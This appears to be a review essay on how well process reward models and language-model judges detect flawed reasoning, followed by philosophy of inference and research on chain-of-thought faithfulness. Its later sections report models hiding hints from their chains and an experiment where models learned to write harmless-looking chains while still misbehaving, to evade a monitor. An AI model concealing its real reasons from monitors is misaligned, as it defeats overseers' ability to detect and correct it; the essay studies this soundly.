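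Graders built for the purpose did no better than most of the language models. Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models (PRMs) and Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible mark without writing any text. Each of the four judged between 41.6% and 67.8% of the spoiled solutions correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored highest, catching 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step. When it missed a flaw, its lowest step score was typically above 0.8, as it was for sound solutions.

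One likely reason is that a PRM may score each step mainly in isolation, so a true step can score well even when its support is missing. Sun and colleagues also suspect that the rollout labels used to train some PRMs contribute to the problem, because a strong model can fill a gap in the reasoning and still reach the right answer.

### Does the right answer cause the mistake?

Sun and colleagues attribute these failures to an answer confirmation bias. The models' written evaluations show that they often solved the problem first and confirmed the answer, then overlooked the flaw or explained it away. A language model sorted these evaluations into categories, and its labels matched a person's for about three quarters of a sample of 100 evaluations. Because written reasoning may not reflect what determined the verdict, the researchers also examined open models' activations, the numbers a network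 computes as it processes text.

Sun and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that makes predictions from a model's activations. The probe used GPT-oss-20B's activations at the end of a solution to predict whether the solution's reasoning was sound. They trained it on sound solutions that the model had accepted and spoiled ones that the model had rejected. On new examples of those two kinds, the probe was right about 89% of the time. On spoiled solutions that the model had accepted, it was right less than half the time.

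They conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict, since soundness always coincided with that verdict in the training examples. It would then classify the accepted solutions as sound just because the model accepted them. Further probes tracked the model's written evaluation, and the probability of soundness they gave these solutions rose from about 0.5 to above 0.8, but that may only show the model approaching its verdict.

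A probe trained on all three groups avoids this problem. Sun and colleagues report that it did little better than chance on the spoiled solutions GPT-oss-20B had accepted, but their breakdown by flaw is hard to reconcile with this. The model rejected 22.8% of the shuffled solutions, while the probe classified 84.0% of them correctly. Even if the probe was right about every solution the model rejected, it must also have been right about 79% or so of those the model accepted. The activations evidently carried information about the scrambled order even when the model accepted the solution.

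The patching experiment tests for a causal effect directly:

1. Take a spoiled solution that the model accepted, and make a copy in which the final answer is one too high.
2. Run the model on the copy and record its activations at the answer.
3. Run the model on the original solution, but replace the activations at the answer with the recorded ones.
4. See whether the verdict changes to "incorrect".

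Replacing the activations in every layer changed between 52% and 86% of verdicts, depending on which of four open models was the grader. Writing the wrong answer into the text changed 51% to 87%, and replacing the activations in a single layer changed 14% to 47%. The rates did not differ significantly between types of flaw.

So the right answer is a cause of the approval. This doesn't show that the right answer hides the flaw, because a solution with a wrong answer should be rejected however good its steps are. In one example, GPT-oss-20B approved a solution to an algebra problem that consisted of empty appeals to grand-sounding principles. After patching, the model rejected it because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, but still didn't object to the missing derivation. Patching sound solutions in the same way would help to separate the two explanations. If the verdicts on sound solutions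 changed just as often, the experiment would have measured only whether models notice wrong answers.

### Are the spoiled solutions really unsupported?

The results also depend on whether the solutions that Sun and colleagues label as invalid really lack support. One of their problems is to find how far Henry travelled between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The spoiled solution goes straight from the 40 miles remaining after the first stop to the answer of 25 miles, omitting the subtraction 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the omission but gave full marks because it judged that the student had done the subtraction without writing it down. Sun and colleagues classify this as a forced rationalization.

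DeepSeek-R1 couldn't know what the student had done. But the 25 miles follow from subtracting the 15 in the question from the 40 in the solution. Sun and colleagues define an invalid step as one that follows from neither the previous steps nor the question's premises, so this step is valid by their definition. The solution leaves the subtraction implicit, but readers can supply it themselves. Easwaran similarly allows gaps in a proof that a relevant expert can fill.

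People were also close to chance on solutions with a missing step, perhaps because many saw nothing wrong. The rubric lists "logical leaps" as a serious fault, but only one of its six examples has a missing step, and that example gets its low mark for invented premises instead. A larger gap in a competition problem could be a real fault if filling it required finding the main idea of the proof.

The label is also doubtful for shuffled solutions. In one problem, Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days, and the solver must find how many hours he has left for Friday. The shuffled solution states the total for the first four days, subtracts it from 52 to get 19, and only then shows how the total was calculated. Every calculation is correct and every figure comes from the question or another line, so a reader can put the lines in order and check them. The shuffling makes the solution incoherent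 in Lee and Hockenmaier's sense and harder to follow, but it doesn't remove any of the support.

GPT-5.4 noted the scrambled order but found no real logical flaw in it. That judgment seems right about whether the steps support the answer, but it violates the rubric, which gives a disordered solution a mark of 1. The same judgment may also explain how a probe could detect the order in models that still approved the solutions.

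Answer confirmation is a less natural explanation when graders overlook missing premises, because a grader that tried to solve the problem would find that it couldn't. In one of the rubric's examples, the problem is to find how many students are catching up on homework, but it includes no figures. The student assumes a class of 24, with half reading and a third playing board games, so the answer is unsupported.

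A circular solution doesn't support its answer, even when the answer is easy to verify. A reader can put 4 into 3x − 5 and get 7, or test the bare assertion that the shop sold 20 child tickets by noting that 40 adult tickets would bring the total to 60. The assertion can be useful to someone who hadn't thought of the answer, but it only gives them a number to try, and the support comes from their own check. The first solution would have supported its answer if it had included the line "3 × 4 − 5 = 7". So the label is right for these solutions, and the models mostly agreed with it.

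The remaining solutions, about half of VAIR, are circular or missing a premise, and they clearly lack support. The table shows the share of spoiled solutions that three open models rejected.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premises | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

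Weighted by the number of solutions of each type, these models rejected 46% to 66% of the whole dataset, but 76% to 87% of the half with reliable labels. Much of the apparent failure therefore comes from solutions whose support is implicit or merely out of order. The remaining failures are still serious, since these models accepted 27% to 37% of the solutions that relied on an invented premise. The PRMs in the Qwen team's study had a similar weakness with naturally occurring errors.

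Judges do much better when they can compare a broken argument with a sound one. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used 500 pairs of answers that reached the same correct result. A language model broke the reasoning of the better answer, so a judge that had preferred it should switch to the other. For example, a broken answer might argue that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. Both answers had the same result, so the judge had to compare their reasoning. As judges, language models from 2026 reacted correctly in a median of 93% of cases. Most graders of reasoning chains, however, see only one solution at a time.

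### Plausible steps that are wrong

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) examined single steps instead of whole solutions. They tested PRMs on PRMBench, a set of solutions containing errors written by language models and checked by people. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best PRM on VAIR, accepted about 95% of correct steps but also 69.3% of incorrect ones. The researchers call this overcredit and trace it partly to the training data. The human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues mark 73.1% of steps as correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions, so a PRM can do well in training by approving most steps.

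Their method, PRISM, published in June 2026, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same text, one right and one wrong. The loss for a pair with scores $r^+$ and $r^-$ is

$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the right step's score rises above the wrong one's. Existing labels supplied about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues expanded these to about 220,000 by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong next step. In a quadratic equation, for instance, the final root is a wrong next step if the simplification that leads to it hasn't appeared yet. Training starts with easy pairs and moves on to harder ones.

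PRISM lowered the share of incorrect steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps that it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. We can compare these two effects using the likelihood ratio, the quantity inside L. The PRM's acceptance of a step became stronger evidence that the step was correct, multiplying the odds by about 1.9 instead of 1.4. Its rejection of a step became weaker evidence of an error, multiplying the odds by 4.2 instead of 7.2.

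Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is a good trade because false approvals do more harm. Suppose a grader passes or fails whole solutions, and we pick one that it passed from a very large number of attempts. The probability that we pick a correct solution is then

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that are correct, α the share of incorrect ones that the grader passes, and β the share of correct ones that it fails. If $p$ is 0.5, α is 0.4 and β is 0, the probability is 0.71 however many attempts we make. If α is 0, the probability is 1, and a high β only means that we need more attempts. But once α is above 0, false rejections matter too. Raising β from 0 to 0.2 in the first example lowers the probability to 0.67.

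The treatment of later steps matters for VAIR because it teaches the PRM to reject a true statement that appears before the steps that support it. That should help the PRM catch assertions and missing steps. It can also mislabel good steps, since some later steps don't depend on the ones in between. For example, the total of 60 tickets could appear in the ticket derivation before or after the line about adult tickets. This may explain some of the extra false rejections.

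PRISM's benefits outside PRMBench were uneven. It made a PRM more useful for guiding searches. When a small model was trained on the PRM's scores, its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 31.2% to 42.5%, but it did slightly worse on olympiad problems. PRISM hardly changed how well the PRM located first errors on ProcessBench, where the PRM's F1 score rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on the easiest problems but fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on one of the olympiad sets.

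### From mathematics to logic and science

ProcessBench contains solutions by 12 language models to math problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. A grader has to locate the first error, so noticing that the answer is wrong isn't enough. But a grader can score well and still miss missing support. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, although it failed to notice half of VAIR's deleted steps and accepted most of PRMBench's incorrect ones.

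*LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a similar test for other subjects. It has 3,595 solutions by 15 models, covering four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution, then discussed their disagreements. The researchers dropped about 15% of the solutions, mostly because no two annotators agreed or annotators found no error behind a wrong answer. The table compares F1 scores on the two benchmarks, with the language models answering without extended reasoning.

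| Grader | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (trained on many subjects) | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 63.8 |

The scores of the PRMs trained on mathematics fell by more than half. Length could explain part of the drop, because the first error is harder to locate in a longer solution, and LSR-Ben's solutions average 13.7 steps while ProcessBench's average 7.1. But the 72-billion-parameter PRM scored only 36.7 on a logic set whose solutions average 8.0 steps. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.5's average to 58.9 and Gemini's to 64.4.

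PRMs and language models made different mistakes. On faulty solutions, the four best PRMs passed over the first error 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 26.6% for the four best language models. The language models more often flagged a step before the first error (28.6% against 22.7%), and GPT-5.5 did so in 41.7% of faulty solutions. The PRMs were weakest on false background knowledge, where they passed over 67.2% of first errors. A PRM trained only on mathematics has had little chance to learn which claims about biology are true, so it can't check the premises of a biological argument.

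The F1 scores combine faulty solutions that reach right answers with those that reach wrong ones, so they measure how well graders find errors in these subjects, but not how much a right answer affects the graders.

### Grading proofs whose conclusion is given

Most proof problems state the conclusion in the question. Every attempt at "prove that N exists" ends with the right answer, that N exists, so a grader that only compares answers would pass them all. Judging whole proofs therefore tests graders in the same way as VAIR, except that many of the errors occur naturally.

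The strictest recent test comes from Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026). They planted errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which produced 48 proofs deserving marks from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical marks, around 0 for chance agreement, and lower when disagreements are larger. Two experts reached 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without either.

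Some models were much too generous, even with the marking scheme. On average, Kimi K2.5 gave about two marks too many, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than one. Ospanov and colleagues then had a model write a defence of each possible mark and repeatedly rate how fair the defences were. This raised Gemini's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average excess to a third of a mark. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't be used on a new theorem.

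Other tests give more favourable results. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, asked judges to pass or fail 1,000 olympiad proofs, with a correct proof and a rubric for reference. When a proof needed a pass from all three cheap open models, human graders agreed with 85.5% of the passes, so about one in seven passed proofs was bad. On a smaller sample, two of the three models did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) reports that its automatic verifier agreed with experts on more than 90% of its judgments of proofs from theoretical computer science research.

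An overall figure like that can hide disagreement about which proofs are correct. On graduate-level graph theory, *GTBench* (2026) found that GPT-5's accuracy was 82% when graded by a model judge and 81% when graded by human experts. But kappas between the judge and individual experts were only 0.48 to 0.64. The judge also classified errors differently from the experts and seemed to have trouble with subtle mistakes in definitions.

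A judge can also give the same proof different marks. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested proof-grading agents that keep notes from earlier sessions. Notes that emphasized rigour lowered the marks for 462 strong proofs in all five models. Notes that emphasized empathy raised the marks for 538 flawed proofs in both Claude Opus models. Nearly all the notes about rigour included an explicit rule for judging the user's work, so the models were partly following instructions. A pass from such a judge is good evidence for a proof only if we also know how often the judge passes flawed proofs when it has the same notes.

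## Must the chain be the model's actual reason for its answer?

Even a perfect judge of proofs could tell us only whether the written argument holds, not whether the model reached its answer through that argument. Philosophers have long discussed the same problem in people, who can have a good argument for a belief but hold it for another reason.

### Having a good reason and using it

Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* describes two jurors who have good evidence that a defendant is guilty and believe that he is. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, but Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. The claim is propositionally justified for both jurors, since both have good reasons for it, but only Miss Knowit's belief is doxastically justified, because she holds it for those reasons. Inferential warrant is closer to propositional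 justification, since it concerns the reasons given in a chain and not what led its author to the conclusion.

The basing relation is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes causal accounts as the most common. On these accounts, a reason has to cause or sustain the belief, but not every cause of a belief is a reason for it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, someone is rattled by seeing Sylvia, drops a cup of tea and scalds a leg. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief "my leg hurts", but it isn't a reason for it. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, which are those that would still make a difference if we held the other causes fixed. This excludes seeing Sylvia, but it also means that the conclusion of a long argument is based only on the last few steps and not on the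 original premises.

On doxastic accounts, believing that a reason is a good one is enough to base a belief on it. Keith Lehrer's case of a superstitious lawyer favours this view. The lawyer believes, from reading cards, that his client is innocent of a murder. He then finds a complicated argument that proves this and sees that it is correct, but only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer thinks the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because the lawyer's belief depends solely on the cards. Doxastic accounts also have trouble with the case of Ezekiel, whose cult leader persuades him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It hardly follows that all his other beliefs are now based on his belief in God.

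A model that remembers the answer 20 and then writes a sound derivation resembles the lawyer. On a causal account, the derivation isn't the model's reason for its answer. On a doxastic account, it could be, if the model can in some sense recognize the derivation as good. Experiments that alter or remove steps test only the causal account.

Someone can base a belief on good reasons and still use those reasons badly. In another of Turri's cases, Mr. Ponens and Mr. Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. Ponens infers by modus ponens that the Spurs will win. Lacy reaches the same conclusion by a rule that lets him infer anything from any two premises. Both beliefs rest on the same good reasons, but only Ponens is justified. To detect the difference, we would have to give both men premises that don't support a conclusion and see whether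 they still draw it.

### Can a language model infer anything?

Inferring also seems to require more than having one thought cause another. Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) gives the example of remembering that it rained last night, knowing that rain makes the streets wet, and concluding that the streets are wet. His Taking Condition requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion for that reason. If taking is a further belief, it may start the regress of Achilles and the Tortoise. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that we can understand inference without this condition, and Boghossian has conceded that quick inferences like the one about rain seem to lack an explicit state of taking.

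Whether a language model could meet such conditions depends partly on whether it has beliefs. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that belief is usually understood as a mental state, and that whether AI systems have minds is highly controversial. He suggests using broader notions that don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. We can then ask whether a model's answer depends on what it represents in an earlier step, without deciding whether the model believes the step or the answer.

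Some philosophers find it harder to deny that models reason than to deny that they have beliefs. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) points out that logic doesn't depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean. So a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't rule out that it reasons. The paper still advises caution, because a model that appears to reason correctly does so by mimicking well-formed arguments. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) is more skeptical, and argues that a model's "reasoning" is not meaningfully separate from its ordinary computation of probable text.

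Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang have argued that language models don't think. They say that a model that thinks must be mostly rational. But its premises would be about patterns of words, which don't support conclusions about the world, so it wouldn't be rational. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply that a bad inference is still an inference, so a model could be badly irrational and still be thinking.

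They themselves credit models with little more, holding that if models think, they only associate, because we can change the transitions between their thoughts only in the ways that change associations, not by giving reasons. If so, no model's answer rests on a reason in the sense that doxastic justification requires. But this view has to account for models such as those in the coin-toss experiment, which answered from totals they had written down. It also assumes a sharp line between association and inference, whereas Cameron Buckner, whose theory Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, treats inference as a refined kind of association in which a thinker classifies cases by similarity. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so more experiments on models may not settle them, though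 experiments can still show whether the answer depends on the steps.

### Four combinations

A chain may or may not support its answer, and the answer may or may not depend on the chain. All four combinations occur.

- *Supported and used.* A model that doesn't know the answer to the ticket sum writes 3c = 60 and works out 20 from it. If we changed the 60 to 90, it would answer 30.
- *Supported but not used.* Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recount a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally it combined remembered patterns, such as the result of adding something near 36 to something near 60, with some calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is a good reason to believe the answer is 95, but it wasn't the method the model used.
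- *Used but not supported.* Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, planted errors in chains by the open model GPT-OSS-20B. In one chain for 252 + 175, a line read "352 + 70 = 822". The model added the remaining 5 and answered 827.
- *Neither.* In another chain, for 148 + 753, an error had brought the running total to 601. The model then gave the correct answer, 901, without finding the error.

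### Causal importance and sufficiency

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., April 2026) proposes one measure of whether the model uses its chain and another of whether the chain is clear enough to check.

For causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut the chain off after its first $k$ tokens and make the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the answer it originally gave, and $p_T$ the probability of that answer after the whole chain of $T$ tokens. Then

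$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $p_k$ and $p_T$. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0, when the probabilities are equal, to 1, when one is 0 and the other is 1. Suppose a model gives the answer, 20, a probability of 0.6 during the first half of the ticket derivation and 1 during the second half. Each cut in the first half scores 0.24 and each later cut scores 0, so the CIR is 0.12. A model that had memorized the answer would give it a probability near 1 throughout, so its CIR would be near 0.

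A low CIR shows that the model could have given the same answer without most of the chain, but the chain may still have influenced the answer. A table with four legs at the corners and one in the middle would stand without the middle leg, but that leg still carries weight. CIR is also low when a model solves a problem in ten lines and spends the next ninety checking its work.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) uses a second model, GPT-4o-mini, as a verifier. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the chain, since otherwise the verifier could just copy it (the problem of answer leakage). They tell the verifier to follow the remaining text $t'$ exactly, without outside knowledge, and to reply "no answer found" if it can't reach an answer. The verifier does this once with the question $q$ and once without it:

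$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\left[\, a_{\text{chain}} = a_{\text{chain}+q} \,\right]$$

Here $a_{\text{chain}}$ is the verifier's answer from $t'$ alone, $a_{\text{chain}+q}$ is its answer from $t'$ and the question, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. A match means the question added nothing the chain lacked.

### What training on answers does to the chain

Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, including small sudokus, matrix manipulation and geometry. The reward depended only on the final answer. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which suggests the model's answer was fixed before it began to write. Some chains only restated the rules of the puzzle. On one logic puzzle, a Llama model ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions,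 and then its answer.

The likely explanation is that these models could learn many of the puzzles without written reasoning. To check, Yu and colleagues trained other copies to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the models that wrote chains were on average 5 percentage points less accurate than those that didn't. On tasks where at least one score ended higher, they were 18 points more accurate.

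Training on answers doesn't always weaken the chain. Both measures, CIR and SR, rose reliably on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On hard competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome rewards seem to preserve the chain's role when the model needs it to find the answer.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to train the model to imitate a few good chains before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks on which both scores were near 0, they collected chains from a stronger model, o3-mini, and trained on the reasoning but not the answers. Without these examples, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. With 512, SR rose to about 0.75 but CIR stayed about the same. Accuracy rose from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63%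 with the larger sets.

The other remedy needs no expert chains. It adds one of the measures to the reward for a correct answer:

$$r = r_{\text{out}} + \alpha \, \text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{out}} + \beta \, \text{CIR}$$

Rewarding either measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its chain, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that deletes any paraphrase of the question, and that score rose too. The extra rewards did not reliably help with tasks the model could hardly do, since the rewards contain no information about how to solve them.

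### Is a sufficient chain a supported one?

SR measures whether a verifier reaches the same answer with and without the question, not whether the chain is valid or true. If a chain misreads the 60 tickets as 90 and concludes that 3c = 90, a verifier that follows it exactly will get 30 both times, so the chain scores 1 even though it isn't grounded in the question.

One of the competition problems shows how this can happen when the answer is right. The task is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. After training, the model wrote a long chain that describes the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculates its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. Yu and colleagues print this chain as an example of the clearer reasoning that training produced. A verifier could do the multiplication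 with or without the question, so the chain would probably count as sufficient, but it is a cancelling chain.

Rewarding the measures directly doesn't remove such faults. One puzzle asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of 1s and 0s alternate. For a string of five 1s followed by six 0s, a model trained with the SR reward counted ten swaps for each of two patterns and concluded that the answer was −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". If any two digits can trade places, three swaps are enough. A model trained with the CIR reward filled two lists with unexplained numbers and answered 557. This is only one example for each reward, but neither reward discourages such faults.

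A good chain can also get a low SR. "Twice as many adult tickets makes three equal parts, so divide the total by three" supports the answer 20 for anyone who has the question. A verifier without the question doesn't have the total, so the chain scores 0. A chain's premises are supposed to come from the question, so the argument isn't flawed just because the reader has to look one up there. Yu and colleagues accept that a chain with a high SR may still lack a necessary step, but they treat a low SR as proof that a chain is vague. That inference is safe only if the chain states everything it needs from the question.

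Another problem is that the formula, read literally, gives a perfect score to a chain so empty that the verifier replies "no answer found" both times. The very low scores for vague chains suggest that this seldom happened, or that Yu and colleagues scored it differently. Either way, SR is best understood as measuring how self-contained a chain is.

### Tests of faithfulness

CIR belongs to a line of research on faithfulness that goes back to 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their chains, the models justified the chosen option and never mentioned the pattern. Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered or removed parts of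 chains and found that models often kept their original answers. Larger models tended to be less faithful.

Later models write much longer chains but still leave out influences on their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints such as "the answer is C" into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Another study that year found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the same training in reasoning. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the result depends on the test, and other researchers have warned that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

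Kang and colleagues found a deeper problem with tests that alter steps. They gave GPT-OSS-20B 256 sums of two three-digit numbers with standard chains, then changed one number in a step. On average, what the model wrote next followed the changed number only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the changed total from the line before, it gave the original total about half the time.

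This is weaker evidence that the chain was for show than it seems. When the researchers let the model continue freely, it explicitly corrected the planted error in 73.3% of 60 chains that they labelled by hand. It followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the remaining 23.3%, it reached the right answer by ignoring the error or adding an odd step to cancel it, as if the answer were already fixed.

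A careful person who found "611 + 30" where the previous line had 511 would also refuse to follow it. The test therefore counts good error-checking as a sign that the model doesn't use its steps. Kang and colleagues then made the change inside the network instead of in the text. This usually altered the result when they changed the middle layers, but not the earliest or latest ones. The researchers suggest that the model uses its early layers to detect a faulty step and then avoids relying on it. If so, a step may affect the answer in an ordinary chain but not when someone alters it for a test. The experiments used one simple task that the model could do without writing anything, so they don't show how often this happens on harder problems.

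Barez and colleagues give four criteria for a faithful chain: its steps must be causally relevant, the conclusion must depend on them, they must include all the critical causes, and the reasoning should be sound. Soundness doesn't belong on this list, because a chain that accurately records a bad inference is still faithful, even though the bad inference is a reason to reject the answer. Barez and colleagues admit that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but they then call the four criteria jointly necessary.

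To see how often researchers assume faithfulness, one study collected 1,000 papers about chains of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from each. In 217 of them (21.7%), a method or a safety argument relied on the chain as an account of the model's internal computation. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37), and it did not decline over the period. Another 15.2% presented chains to readers as explanations but based no method or safety argument on them. Some of those papers may need the chain only to support its conclusion, if readers can check the explanation themselves.

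### Which uses need a faithful chain?

Someone deciding whether to accept an answer usually needs only a chain that supports it. The superstitious lawyer could present his complicated argument to a jury, and jurors who followed it could justifiably believe on that basis that his client was innocent, even though his own belief rests on the cards. Similarly, a reader who checks the ticket derivation has a good reason to believe the answer is 20, whether or not the model retrieved that answer from memory.

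This works only if the reader can check the premises. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and whose chain reports "no obstacles ahead". An engineer with no other view of the road has to treat that line as testimony, which is useful only if it is connected in the right way to what the system detected. An unfaithful chain is also more likely to leave out a defeater, because a model that already has its answer may select only the considerations that favour it. A reader can rule this out by comparing the chain with the whole record, but few will have done so.

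Monitoring, by contrast, requires a chain that shows what is driving the model's behaviour, because a monitor reads chains for signs that the model is cheating on a task or planning something harmful. Even a flawless argument for an action is no help if the model acted for another reason. An argument for doing harm is a warning even if it is invalid. The chain doesn't have to be complete, since one revealing line can be enough. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks they can't do without writing out their reasoning. They also cite an experiment in which researchers made a monitor's verdict part of the reward, and models learned to write harmless-looking chains while continuing to misbehave.

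Predicting what a model will do next also requires faithfulness. Suppose a model copies a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and justifies it with correct textbook medicine. A doctor who can verify the findings and the textbook reasoning has good grounds to accept this diagnosis. But the explanation doesn't help the doctor predict the next patient's diagnosis, which the model may copy from a different case.
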